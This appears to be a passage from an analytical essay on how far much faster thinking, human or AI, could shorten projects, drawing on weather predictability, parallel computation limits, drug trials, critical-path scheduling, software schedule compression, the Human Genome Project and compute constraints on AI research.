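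Physical laws can't be broken, but they often rule out less than they seem to. Amodei gives the example of the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information. Present chips use millions of times more than this for each operation, so the law doesn't currently limit them. It also applies only to erasing, so a computer could in principle use less energy by running each calculation backwards instead of erasing the intermediate results, although this takes extra steps and memory. The speed of light is a stricter limit, but a planner can reduce its effects by putting its computers closer together.

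Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first. Over time, he writes, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors, even if they never fully dissolve". He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order. For a planner with a deadline, that speed and order matter more than whether a workaround exists.

### Chaos

Amodei's remaining limit, intrinsic complexity, is easiest to calculate for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, then a measurement that is M times more accurate at the start extends the useful forecast by

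extra days = d × log₂ M.

| Improvement in the first measurement | Extra days if errors double every 2 days | Extra days if they double every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 | 17 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 50 |
| 1 million times | 40 | 100 |
| 1 trillion times | 80 | 199 |

If the error doubles every two days, making the starting measurement a million times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 40 days. Another 40 days would require another million-fold improvement. More computing power helps even less without a better measurement, because computation can't remove the error in the starting measurement.

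Weather is probably even harder to predict than this. The belief that nobody can forecast it more than about two weeks ahead goes back to a 1966 report that errors in an early model doubled every five days. But in the atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the real butterfly effect. In physics-based models, very small differences in the starting weather grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, because they begin in small, fast-moving air currents and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before.

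Suppose halving the measurement error extends a forecast by two days, and each further halving adds two-thirds as much as the last. The total gain can never exceed six days, however good the measurements become. These numbers are made up, but estimates for the real atmosphere follow a similar pattern. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a finding that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

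Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They took Google DeepMind's GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. With the adjusted conditions, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and retained some skill for about 33 days. This is good evidence that the model can follow real weather for about four weeks from the right starting conditions. But finding those conditions required the later weather, which a forecaster doesn't have. When the researchers gave the same conditions to a different model, its errors fell by at most 21%, so some of the adjustments had probably corrected GraphCast's own mistakes. No one yet knows whether such conditions can be found in time to make a forecast.

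AI models now rival the best physics-based weather forecasts after training on about 40 years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next. AI models instead learn general patterns, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. They overcame the data limit because it applied to only one method, but the limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast has hardly changed.

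A planner can often avoid needing a long forecast. A rocket crew can't know today which days two months from now will be calm, but it can have the rocket ready and launch on the first calm day. A farmer can plant a crop that survives both wet and dry summers. Averages are easier to predict than particular days, so an engineer can design a bridge for a century of storms without knowing when any of them will come. Only a plan that depends on the exact weather on a distant date has to wait until that date is close.

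### Calculations that extra processors don't speed up

Some calculations also seem to contain an unavoidable wait. The method of rounds finds 1,024 running totals in ten rounds because many additions can happen at once. A problem is efficiently parallel, or in the class NC, if it can be solved in a number of rounds that grows no faster than some power of log n, where n is the size of the problem. The number of processors must also grow no faster than some power of n. The class P includes every problem in NC, and consists of the problems that a single processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n.

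The hardest problems in P to divide among processors are called P-complete. *What Every Computer Scientist Needs To Know About Parallelization* (2025) gives the standard example, which is working out a circuit's output from its diagram and inputs. A gate near the end can't produce its result until the gates before it have produced theirs. An efficient parallel method for any P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P, which most experts doubt is possible.

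As of October 2025, nobody had proved that any of these calculations needs a long chain of steps whatever method is used. *Quantum precomputation* (2025) describes the question as open since 1981, with progress on proving a minimum stalled for more than 30 years. The best proven minimum for some calculations was a chain of about 3 log n steps, or roughly 60 for a million inputs. Experts expect the true minimum for some problems to be vastly larger. The paper also reports a parallel method for a family of quantum circuits that the researchers Moore and Nilsson had conjectured had none.

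*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that several practical problems are inherently serial, including predicting the motion of many interacting bodies and making a series of decisions. If this is right, a planner can't simulate such a system much faster just by adding processors. But the hypothesis concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. A parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give an answer that is close enough. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern similarly argues that people who think the theory of computation will keep AI weak overlook extra resources and the large benefits that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

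Whether a sequential calculation slows down a fast thinker depends on where the thinker's speed comes from. If it performs each step faster than a person, it also finishes a long chain of steps sooner. If it gets more thinking done by running thousands of copies of itself, the copies don't help, because each step can't start until the one before it is finished. If the calculation runs on an ordinary computer, it is equally slow whether a person or an AI started it.

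Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, tried to create an unavoidable wait by locking a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen time had passed. They wanted a puzzle that extra computers couldn't speed up, just as "two women can't have a baby in 4.5 months". Hiding the message behind a key that people have to guess doesn't work, because a thousand computers can guess a thousand times as fast.

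The puzzle uses repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two secret primes to get n, then chooses t, the number of squarings the solver must do. The solver starts with a number such as 2, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, squares that remainder, and so on. Each squaring needs the result of the last, so extra computers hardly help.

With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Starting from 2 and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16, which is the answer. The maker can skip nearly all of this. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Anyone who knows the primes can subtract one from each, multiply the results to get 60, and replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2⁴, or 16. Anyone can split 77 into 7 and 11, but when the primes are hundreds of digits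 long, no known method lets an ordinary computer factor n in a reasonable time, although a large enough quantum computer could.

In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Solving it required about 80 trillion squarings, which he meant to take 35 years. In his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he explains that he allowed for computers to become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after that. Two solutions arrived in 2019, about 15 years before MIT expected them.

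| Solver | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A 1999 computer, by Rivest's estimate | 3,000 | About 850 years |
| Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, using software | About 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| A team with specially configured chips | About 15 million | 2 months |

Neither solver found a way to skip a squaring, just as Rivest had intended, but he misjudged how long each one would take. People could make the same mistake about physical steps. Even if every plan for developing a drug includes a test on living cells, that test may not always take five days.

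Later puzzles failed in a more basic way. Several teams designed *verifiable delay functions*, which are meant to be slow to calculate but very quick to check. Three of these functions, Sloth++, VeeDo and MinRoot, relied on the assumption that nobody could do a certain calculation much faster by using many processors. According to *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, leading experts refuted this assumption in three days. Few people could use their method, which needs about 34 million processors and a huge memory, but a designer who wants to guarantee a delay has to consider the best-equipped attacker. Alex Biryukov, one of the experts, told the University of Luxembourg that the result shows how hard it is to make claims about the time limits of calculations.

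### Facts that take time to appear

Some facts don't exist yet when a planner wants to know them. If a drug causes harm only after 20 years, nobody can observe the harm in people who have taken it for one year.

Recruiting more people, as the vaccine makers did, doesn't shorten this kind of delay. If a side effect takes at least five years to develop, following a million people for one year will reveal no cases. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol (DES). In 1971, doctors in Boston linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who became ill between the ages of 15 and 22. Even a study of every pregnancy in the country could not have found those cancers within a year of the births. A study in mice, which mature in about six weeks, might have given a warning much sooner.

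Engineers can often speed up wear in a material. A hinge opened ten times a day will open 36,500 times in ten years, and a machine that opens it every two seconds can do that in about 20 hours. Heat can speed up slow chemical changes. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction doubles in speed with every 10°C rise, so ten years of ageing at 25°C takes about seven and a half months at 65°C and eight weeks at 85°C.

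The hotter test is quicker but harder to trust. At 85°C the plastic may soften or react in ways it never would at room temperature, and then the test measures a different kind of failure. It also won't reveal damage from sunlight or salt water. An engineer who knows what causes the wear can choose the right test, but one working with a new material may have to leave samples outside for ten years to find out.

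Doctors use early indicators, called *surrogate measures*, in much the same way. A trial might measure blood pressure for a few months instead of waiting years to count strokes. This works if the drug affects the outcome only through what the doctors measure. If the drug also has other effects, the measure can improve while patients get worse.

Two drugs for irregular heartbeats, encainide and flecainide, improved a surrogate measure but more than doubled the death rate. People who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s by comparing the drugs with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared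 with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

More thought might have led someone to suspect this, since doctors already knew that such drugs sometimes caused dangerous heart rhythms. But they couldn't have worked out by thought alone whether the harm outweighed the benefit, and it took ten months of waiting to find out.

Surrogate measures can be reliable when people have checked them against the final outcome. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood is a good early measure of whether an HIV drug works, because earlier trials followed patients long enough to show that those with less virus stayed healthier. A planner can use this measure without repeating that wait, but it can't be as sure about a drug that works in a completely new way.

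Amodei thinks that reliable measures of ageing may be the most important thing researchers need to extend human life, because they would allow quick rounds of experiments. He adds that these measures must be impossible to game. A planner that screens thousands of drugs for the best score will tend to find some that change the score without slowing ageing, much as in the optimizer's curse. Amodei also admits that people might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without knowing it yet. Making people live longer could then require less waiting than proving that they do. A planner willing to act without proof can skip the wait for it, but risks repeating the mistake with the heart drugs.

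### Workarounds nobody has found yet

The sceptical view still had strong defenders in 2026. In the interview that *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes, Amodei argues that intelligence has diminishing returns. He says the ceiling is very high in chess, but in biology "at some level you just have to try things", so change can only happen at a finite rate. In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet went further, conjecturing that intelligence itself has an upper bound. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere. He accepted that machines would have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

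Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised Amodei's 2024 essay for assuming that AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best people for five to ten years. A more general reply came out of the discussion of his criticism. For most of Amodei's bottlenecks, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided, because AI systems could put many times more thought into a problem than our whole civilisation has ever spent on one topic.

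One participant in the 2026 discussion took this further, arguing that the laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle experiments are mostly a way to reduce calculation. Others replied that the laws describe how things change but not what the world contains, so nobody could use them to work out how a dog's liver functions without first knowing what a dog is. They still doubted that a superintelligence would need anywhere near as many experiments as people do. Their position seems more reasonable, since researchers have found many ways to learn more from each test but no way to do without tests.

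The general reply is right about individual limits, since experts have often been wrong to think that no workaround exists. But a fast overall result needs a workaround for *every* long wait on the critical path. Suppose a plan has five consecutive 20-day waits, and each has an independent 80% chance of having a workaround that removes it entirely. The probability that all five waits disappear is only 33%, even though the probability that all five remain is just 0.03%. On average, one wait remains and the plan takes 20 days instead of 100, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the waits that remain.

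The burden of proof depends on how a claim will be used. Someone who predicts that an AI will complete a project in a day should be able to describe a plan that takes a day. Someone who relies on a delay for safety should have to show that the delay will hold. A government that expects a month's warning because a weapon takes a month to build needs to know, like the designers of MinRoot, that nobody can do it faster. Failing to think of a faster way is weak evidence that none exists. If there is an even chance that an unknown workaround cuts the month to three days, the government has an even chance of getting almost no warning. The attacker, however, can't plan around a workaround until it finds one.

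An unknown workaround also becomes less likely after people have searched hard and found nothing. If there is a 50% chance that one exists, and a thorough search would find it 80% of the time if it did, then a failed search lowers the chance to about 17%. The limit on weather forecasts therefore deserves more trust than MinRoot did, because meteorologists have worked on it for decades, while MinRoot was at most a few years old when experts broke its main assumption. But even a long human search may be small compared with what AI could do. At 100 times human speed, a single AI system could do 50 years of thinking about a problem in six months. If it found a shortcut, people who were relying on the delay might not learn of it until someone used it.

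## What human project planning shows

The second objection was that human planners have found few good shortcuts in decades of looking. Their experience is the closest thing we have to a test of how much time extra thought can save, but much of the evidence is about how far a team can shorten a plan it has already chosen, which is a narrower question.

### The critical path method

Just before Christmas 1956, the chemical company DuPont asked an engineer, Morgan Walker, to see what he could do about scheduling. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that friends told him nothing could be done and that he had committed political suicide by accepting. In January he began working with James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, and within months they had developed the critical path method.

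Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, separate two tasks that managers used to do together. Planning means listing every job and the jobs that must come before it. Scheduling means putting the plan on a calendar. A computer works forwards through the plan to find the earliest each job could start, and backwards from the end to find the latest it could finish without delaying the project. A job is critical if it needs all the time between its earliest start and its latest finish.

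Each job also has a normal duration, which is how long it takes when done the cheapest way, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible and costs more. The method usually assumes that the cost rises in a straight line between the two. The computer starts with every job at its normal duration, then shortens the project a little at a time, always speeding up the set of critical jobs that adds the least cost. It stops when the project can't be shortened further. This produces a curve showing the lowest cost for each project duration. The curve usually starts out nearly flat, and at DuPont, cutting the first weeks from the schedule added very little cost.

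A job's crash duration can reflect a small change in how the job is done. Kelley's example was quick-setting concrete, which costs more than ordinary concrete but hardens sooner. The scheduling method can select such an option only if someone has already listed it, and it does not search for a different set of jobs.

### Where crashing stops

The pump example shows why the savings run out. The engineer's longest chain takes 30 days and includes the ten-day delivery of the board. The other chain, which includes eight days of programming, takes 27. Suppose the manufacturer can shorten delivery to as little as four days, at $100 for each day saved, and a second programmer can cut up to two days from the programming, at $400 for each day saved. Nothing can shorten the other steps.

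| Days cut from delivery | Engineer's total, in days | Engineer's extra cost | Total at 100 times the thinking speed | Extra cost at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $0 | 15.15 | $0 |
| 3 | 27 | $300 | 12.15 | $300 |
| 5 | 25 | $1,300 | 10.15 | $500 |
| 6 | 25 | $1,400 | 9.15 | $600 |

Saving each of the first three days costs the engineer $100. Both chains then take 27 days, so saving another day means shortening both, which costs $500. After two more days, the engineer can't shorten the software work any further, so cutting a sixth day from delivery doesn't finish the project sooner. The engineer has shortened the project from 30 days to 25, or by 17%.

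The fast planner writes the software in two hours, so that chain never becomes critical. Each day cut from delivery shortens the project by a full day, and the total falls by 40% for less than half the money. Crashing a slow step can therefore be worth more to a fast thinker than to a person, because the thinking steps that would limit a person's savings take the fast thinker almost no time.

### What DuPont saved

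DuPont first tried the method on a live project in the winter of 1957–58, for a new $10 million chemical plant. Six engineers who had taken a 40-hour course planned its construction separately from the usual scheduling group. According to Kelley and Walker, the computer's calculations showed that the company could finish two months before the authorised date at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for a 1% increase in variable direct costs. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical, so only those needed speeding up. The engineers also found that only seven of 156 deliveries were critical, and three of those weren't on the usual group's list of critical deliveries.

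Nobody ran the project from the new schedule, so these savings were only calculated. Kelley and Walker admit that the two free months may have been padding or error in the original estimate.

DuPont's works in Louisville provide better evidence, because the company did use the method there. The plant made a chemical that could detonate by itself, so workers had to stop production for almost any maintenance. The method cut the average shutdown from 125 hours to 93, and Kelley and Walker expected faster work on the critical jobs to cut it to 78. They attribute the 32 hours already saved mainly to better analysis. On their figures, rethinking the schedule saved about twice as much time as they expected to save by speeding up the critical jobs. However, they had a product to sell by 1959. They also had no similar plant for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention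 paid to the shutdowns.

Planners also differ a lot in how well they arrange the same work. In training courses they later ran, Kelley and Walker gave classes of 20 to 30 people a list of 16 jobs for renewing a pipeline, with the duration of each. A typical class produced nine or ten different plans, lasting from 270 to 380 hours. The shortest took 29% less time than the longest.

Competition does not reliably push companies to adopt shortcuts, and a company can leave one unused for years even after measuring its benefit. By 1959, DuPont's savings at Louisville alone had paid for the method's development five times over. But interest faded when the chief engineer who had backed it retired, and Kelley and colleagues report that the engineering department did not make it standard practice until 1968.

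### The 25% limit in software

The best-known limit on shortening projects comes from software. In 1981 the engineer Barry Boehm argued that no team can finish a software project in less than about 75% of its nominal time, the duration at which it costs least. He called anything shorter the "impossible region". Griffiths (2015) writes in *Using the PNR Curve to Convert Effort to Schedule* that Boehm examined over 750 projects that had tried to beat the nominal time, and that none got below 75%. The figure of 750 projects is hard to reconcile with Boehm's own cost model, COCOMO, which he based on 63 projects.

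The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer restates the claim as the "Shortest Possible Schedule theorem", which says that more money and people can shorten a project's schedule by no more than 25%. In *A theorem of software engineering*, Meyer concedes that the result is empirical, not logical, but thinks it is as close to a universal law as software management has. The main support is a survey by the software engineer Steve McConnell, who plotted curves from several published studies and cost models. The curves differ on how much each saved week costs, but none allows the schedule to shrink by more than 25%.

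Some of this agreement comes from how people built the models. One widely used model, SEER-SEM, treats any schedule shorter than its own optimum as impossible, and COCOMO's scale for compressed schedules ends at 75%. Models like these are therefore not independent evidence of a limit.

In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort* (2005), Yang, Chen and colleagues, including Boehm, checked the limit against the schedules of 161 industry projects. They compared how long each project took with how long it should have taken according to the updated COCOMO model. They then checked whether the result matched the organisation's own rating of how compressed the schedule had been. It matched for only 26 projects. Of the 99 projects rated as having a normal schedule, 19 had finished in less than 77% of the calculated time.

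These 19 projects suggest that the impossible region may not be empty, but they don't prove it, because the model may have overestimated how long they should take. Since calculated duration grows roughly with the cube root of effort, the model would have to overestimate effort by more than a factor of two for that error alone to produce a ratio of 0.77. But the formula linking effort to duration has errors of its own. In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort in COCOMO II Model*, Hussain, Khoja and colleagues (2008) took the possibility of such short schedules seriously enough to add a rating for schedules compressed by more than 25%, using data from 15 projects.

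The evidence that compressing a schedule raises a project's cost is stronger than the evidence for an exact limit on compression. The COCOMO estimation model originally added 23% to a project's cost for finishing in 75% of the nominal time, and later versions add 43%. Yang and colleagues found that the median project among those rated most compressed took 94% more effort than the model predicted before adjusting for schedule.

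The nominal time also depends on how the team does the work. QSM's *The Impossible Region, Revisited* gives three versions of the rule that duration in months is a constant times the cube root of effort in person-months. The constant was 2.15 in 1978, 2.5 in Boehm's 1981 book and 2.0 for projects completed this century. QSM, which sells estimation software, concludes that running a team has changed little in 40 years. With the modern constant, a project of 64 person-months takes eight months, which Boehm's 25% limit would allow the team to shorten to six. But if the team finds existing software that does most of the job and leaves only eight person-months of work, the nominal time falls by half, to four months, without breaking the limit.

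### Adding people

In 1975 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, which takes time from people who already know the project. A larger team also has more coordinating to do. Four people form six pairs who may need to talk to one another, and 32 people form 496.

QSM's *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression* compared small and large teams in the company's records of completed projects. For an information system of 100,000 lines of code, teams of 32 finished only about a week sooner than teams of four. The larger teams used 178 person-months, compared with 24.5 for the smaller ones, and created more than five times as many defects, which took time to fix. But managers probably give large teams harder projects, even when the amount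 of code is the same, so the comparison may well understate what the extra people achieved.

Meyer thinks Brooks's law mostly describes bad management, and that a competent manager can often speed up a project by enlarging the team. Studies of open-source software disagree about team size, with some finding that larger teams are more productive per person. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to settle this with 201 carefully chosen GitHub projects and over 100,000 developers. They found that each person produces less as the team grows, and that changes in how people collaborate can explain the drop. They also showed that careless choices of data and measures can reverse the result. A drop in output per person is a weaker claim than Brooks's, because the team's total output can still rise. If 20 people are each 30% less productive than ten people were,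 the team still produces 40% more.

Builders have similar trouble when they hurry. *Quantifying the Impact of Schedule Compression on Labor Productivity* uses data from 66 mechanical and 37 sheet metal projects in the United States to model how much productivity contractors lose when their schedules are shortened. *Effects of Schedule Pressure on Construction Performance* concludes that the time gained by hurrying is often barely worth the effort.

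Nearly all of this evidence concerns crashing, where a team does the same job with more people or in less time. Very little of it covers teams that find another way to reach the goal. Also, most of the work in a software project is thinking, which is slow because people have to divide it among themselves. One mind working 100 times faster than a person wouldn't need to train newcomers or hold meetings, but a hundred copies working at human speed would have to coordinate, so Brooks's law might well apply to them.

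### The Human Genome Project

The Manhattan Project and the Covid vaccine makers saved time mainly by reordering and overlapping their steps, whereas the Human Genome Project changed the steps themselves by changing its method.

In October 1990 an international group of laboratories began a project to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, which they planned to finish in 15 years for $3 billion. In April 2003 they announced that they had finished, two and a half years early. The American share of the cost was about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, somewhat less than planned.

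The laboratories used a technique called Sanger sequencing throughout. A chemical reaction makes many copies of a piece of DNA, each stopping at a random letter, and a dye marks which letter that is. Sorting the copies by length then gives the letters in order, but only for several hundred letters at a time. In the early years, technicians sorted the copies in slabs of gel that they poured themselves, and they loaded the samples by hand. In the late 1990s, the laboratories switched to machines that sorted the copies in thin tubes, loaded the samples automatically and ran almost around the clock. The cost of each finished letter fell from about $10 in 1990 to less than 9 cents in 2002.

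Sequencing the human genome at $10 a letter would have cost $30 billion. The planners of 1990 were therefore counting on improvements that nobody had made yet, and spent the first years on maps, better technology and the genomes of smaller organisms. The laboratories did most of the sequencing near the end, going from about a tenth of the genome to more than nine-tenths in roughly 15 months up to June 2000.

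A rival plan cut out one of the slow steps. The public laboratories first broke the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters and mapped where each piece belonged. After that, they broke up each piece, read the fragments and used a computer to join them where they overlapped. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would skip the mapping. It would break up the whole genome at once, read millions of fragments and use a computer to work out their order. Venter expected this to take three years and cost about $300 million.

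Many experts doubted that this "whole-genome shotgun" would work, because about half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, and a fragment from a repeat could fit in thousands of places. Celera addressed this by reading both ends of longer pieces whose approximate length it knew. If one end had a unique sequence, Celera could work out where the repeated sequence at the other end belonged. The company tested the method on the fruit fly, then read about 27 million fragments of human DNA in nine months. In June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together.

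Celera replaced years of laboratory mapping with computation, the kind of substitution a fast thinker would look for. But the race doesn't show how much time this saved, because Celera started eight years later, used new sequencing machines, and added the public project's data to its own. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's assembly had depended on those data, which Celera's scientists disputed. Competition also sped up the public project, whose leaders moved their target for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 a few months after Venter's announcement.

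Measured against the original schedule, the project saved only about 17% of the time, which is well within Boehm's limit. This figure doesn't show much about the effect of changing methods, because the schedule already assumed large changes. Better methods have since saved far more time. In 2021 a team led by Stanford scientists sequenced a patient's genome in five hours and two minutes, partly because it had the earlier genome as a guide. The sequencing machines also took chemists and engineers many years to develop, and much of that time went on building and testing. A planner that thought 100 times faster might have thought of these machines in 1990, but it couldn't have used them until they had been built and tested.

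The Human Genome Project's goal also shifted slightly. The sequence announced as finished in 2003 lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly long stretches of repetitive DNA. Another group completed the sequence in 2022 with machines that read much longer fragments.

### Power without waiting for the grid

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI avoided a long wait on a construction project in Memphis, Tennessee. It wanted to train AI models there on 100,000 specialised chips, which needed about 150 megawatts of electricity. The local grid could supply about 8 megawatts at first, and the rest required a new substation and the approval of the regional power authority.

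The company moved into an empty factory instead of building one, and generated its own power with gas turbines brought in on trailers. Musk said the installation took 122 days. The chips were in use by the summer of 2024, but the substation wasn't ready until May 2025, so on-site power saved roughly nine or ten months. Adding electricians to the substation project, however many, probably wouldn't have saved as much time.

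The plan also skipped a legal step. The company ran the turbines without air pollution permits, on the theory that temporary units didn't need them. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 turbines on the site, near neighbourhoods that already had poor air. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act, which allows fines of more than $100,000 a day for each violation. In July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines and required pollution controls.

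Obeying the law might have delayed the company less than this suggests. It applied for the permit in January 2025, and approval took about six months. If it had applied in the spring of 2024 and waited as long, it could have had permitted turbines by that autumn or winter, still months before the substation was ready. The decision to use turbines instead of waiting for the substation was largely separate from the decision to run them without a permit, and most of the legal risk came from the lack of a permit.

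Neither idea was new. Remote mines and hospitals have long generated their own electricity. Most developers connected to the grid because it was cheaper and they could wait, much as a slow planner would choose plan A over plan C. In 2024, finishing a month sooner became more valuable to developers.

### Why plans run late

Human planners may also fail to save time because of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56. Even if everything went as badly as it could, they expected to take an average of 49 days.

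Large projects have a poor record too. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies them, has collected data on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries.

| Outcome | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Within budget | 47.9% |
| Within budget and on time | 8.5% |
| Within budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

These figures measure how accurately people forecast, not how fast their plans were. If a contractor finds a way to build a bridge in two years instead of five but promises it in 18 months, the project counts as late. So the figures don't show that shortcuts are rare, but they do show that planners' estimates are unreliable, which makes the optimizer's curse worse when someone compares plans by their estimated duration.

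Faster thinking would prevent some of these errors, including a purely mathematical one. Kelley and Walker pointed out that PERT, a scheduling method the US Navy developed at about the same time as theirs, underestimates how long projects take because it uses the average duration of each job. Suppose a builder needs two deliveries, and each is equally likely to take 8 days or 12. Each takes 10 days on average, but the builder has to wait for the later one, which takes 12 days three times out of four. The average wait is 11 days, and with ten such deliveries it is almost 12. A planner with time to calculate the whole range of outcomes wouldn't make this mistake.

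Other errors come from how people think, and more thought may not help. Kahneman described a textbook-writing team whose members all guessed that the book would take about two years. He then asked one of them, an expert on such projects, how long similar teams had taken. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess. The book took eight years. The team had imagined their own plan in detail instead of looking up past cases, which takes only minutes of thought. A fast thinker with the same habit would reach the same wrong answer sooner.

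Flyvbjerg also blames deliberate understatement. People who want funding have a reason to promise low costs and early dates, and thinking faster wouldn't remove that reason. Faster thinking also wouldn't reveal what is underground before anyone digs.

Even so, Flyvbjerg's main advice favours a fast thinker. He recommends planning slowly and building quickly, because mistakes cost less to fix on paper than on a building site, and a long construction period leaves more time for things to go wrong. Managers often do the opposite because they are under pressure to show progress. A planner that thinks at 100 times human speed could do a year of careful design in less than four days. Flyvbjerg's data also suggest that it should prefer plans made of parts that people have already built thousands of times. The average cost overrun is about 1% for solar power, which repeats one small unit many times,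 and 120% for nuclear power stations.

### How far the analogy goes

The best argument for the analogy is that planning is cheap. Kelley and colleagues later estimated that the first live test at DuPont cost about $66,000, including programming and computer time, or two-thirds of 1% of the cost of the plant. Companies that stood to gain millions from finishing early could have paid for ten times as much planning. If more planning reliably made projects much faster, some of those companies should have noticed.

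Looking for a better plan takes time as well as money. If 100 days of further study would save 30 days of construction, a human team should start building instead, while a planner at 100 times human speed would study for one day and finish 29 days sooner. A human team can keep studying during construction, but by then it has poured the foundations and signed the contracts, so it can change less of the plan. Human teams therefore stop looking early, and their records can't show what they would have found by continuing.

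A company cannot get 100 days of thought in one day by hiring 100 planners, because they would have to coordinate like any other large team. People also get tired, forget details and move to other jobs.

The human record is better evidence for some goals than for others. Contractors have built millions of houses, so a fast thinker is unlikely to find a much faster way to build one with ordinary tools and materials. Nobody has looked for faster ways to do a project that has never been tried. Human experience also counts for more where people were in a hurry, because most planners are trying to save money, and the cheapest plan often includes a lot of waiting.

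During the Louisville shutdowns, planners couldn't know exactly what a reactor needed until workers had opened it. A new analysis of a project took between a day and six weeks, but a shutdown lasted only about four days, so the planners prepared up to a dozen standard schedules in advance and picked the closest. A planner 100 times faster could have done six weeks of analysis in ten hours, and so drawn up a new schedule for each reactor after seeing inside it. The crew would still have needed time to open the reactor and do the repairs.

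## AI research as a test case: how far thinking replaces computing power

Most project planners never try to replace a slow step with huge amounts of thinking, because they can't get that much thinking done. AI companies may soon be able to in their own research. To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code, train a model with the change and see whether it does better. The thinking gets faster if AI systems do it, but the training doesn't, because it needs specialised chips that are in short supply. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments a month, however fast its researchers think.

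Economists and forecasters have estimated how much this matters. If better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating without new hardware. Writers on the subject call this a *software intelligence explosion*. The main objection is that a shortage of computing power, or *compute*, would hold back the experiments.

The compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Researchers found these savings partly by running experiments on a fast-growing supply of chips, so the figure doesn't show how much they could have saved by thinking alone.

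### A formula for partial replacement

Amdahl's formula leaves no room for replacing experiments with thought. Economists have a more flexible one:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of thinking and Y is the pace of progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters. The formula takes a kind of average of K and L, and ρ (rho) sets which kind. At ρ = 1 it is the ordinary weighted average, so enough thinking could make up for having no compute at all. As ρ falls, the scarcer input counts for more. When ρ is very negative, Y is the smaller of K and L.

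The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. In this formula, it stays constant at 1/(1 − ρ), however much of each input there is.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1 and equal weights, Y then approaches 2^(1/|ρ|) and never exceeds it.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Limit |
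|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | None |

The first row is Amdahl's law, because at ρ = −1 the formula becomes 1/(α + (1 − α)/L), where α is the slow share and L is the thinking speed-up. A lower ρ would describe thinking that runs alongside the experiments, as the pump software did with the delivery, so that speeding up the thinking saves almost nothing.

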